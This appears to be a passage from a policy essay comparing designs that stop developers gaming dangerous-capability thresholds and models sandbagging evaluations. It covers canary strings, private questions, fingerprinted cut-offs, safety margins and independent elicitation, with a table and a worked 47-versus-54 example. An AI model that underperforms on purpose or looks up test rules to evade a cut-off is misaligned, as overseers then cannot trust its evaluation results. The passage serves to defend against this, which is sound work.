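A developer could publish its rule in full and not train its models on it. Test-makers already add "canary strings" to their questions, unique sequences of characters that developers can search for to exclude those questions from training data. The EU code mentions these for test data. Adding one to a safety framework would take minutes, but nobody appears to have proposed this in a published framework or tested whether it works.

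Filtering training data for a marker string would work badly on its own, because news articles, commentaries and forum posts repeat the rule without the string. Filtering by subject would catch more of them, but also a good deal of harmless writing about AI policy. A model with web access could still look the rule up during a test, so evaluators would have to block those pages too.

This takes nothing away from outsiders, since anyone can still read the rule. It doesn't stop the developer from targeting the cut-off, and it probably does little about the model for now, because there is little evidence that a published cut-off helps a model underperform.

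### Putting the designs together

| Design | Effect on developer gaming | Effect on model sandbagging | Cost to accountability | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Stops training on the exact test | Stops memorising, but not recognition | Outsiders can't check the questions | US nuclear tests |
| Cut-off lodged with a regulator | Prevents later changes if the deadline is before the test | Hides the number | The public relies on the regulator | Partly, in the EU code |
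| Fingerprint | Prevents later changes | Hides the number until after the test | Delay | Researchers, but no developer for a threshold |
| Safety margin | Makes the necessary shortfall larger | The same | None if the margin is public and fixed | Google DeepMind, EU code |
| Proof of inability | Removes the benefit of weak evidence | None without good elicitation | None | METR's template |
| Gradual safeguards | Removes the cliff, but rewards every cheap point | The same | Little | Partly, by Google DeepMind |
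| Several tests | Makes targeted training less useful | Requires consistent underperformance | None if all results are public | METR's template |
| Independent elicitation | Removes the cheapest option | Helps bring out hidden ability | Outsiders have to trust the evaluators | In part, by government institutes and others |
| Rule kept out of training data | None | Probably small | None | Nobody, apparently |

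A developer could combine several of these for the 50% rule. On 1 March, it publishes the threshold in words, the safeguards that follow and a promise to use the higher of two scores. It also posts a fingerprint of the full rule and gives a copy to an auditor, who can object if the cut-off is absurd. On 1 April, it commits to one version of the model. An outside team then spends 20 business days testing that version on tasks the developer hasn't seen, while the developer runs its own planned test.

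In early May, the developer reports a score of 47 and the outside team reports 54. The developer then publishes the file, so anyone can confirm that it set the cut-off at 50 before the test and must now apply the safeguards. The model may have read in training that such abilities bring restrictions, but it can't have read the number 50. The developer knew the number before testing, and without the outside team's test, its own score of 47 would have kept the model below the cut-off.
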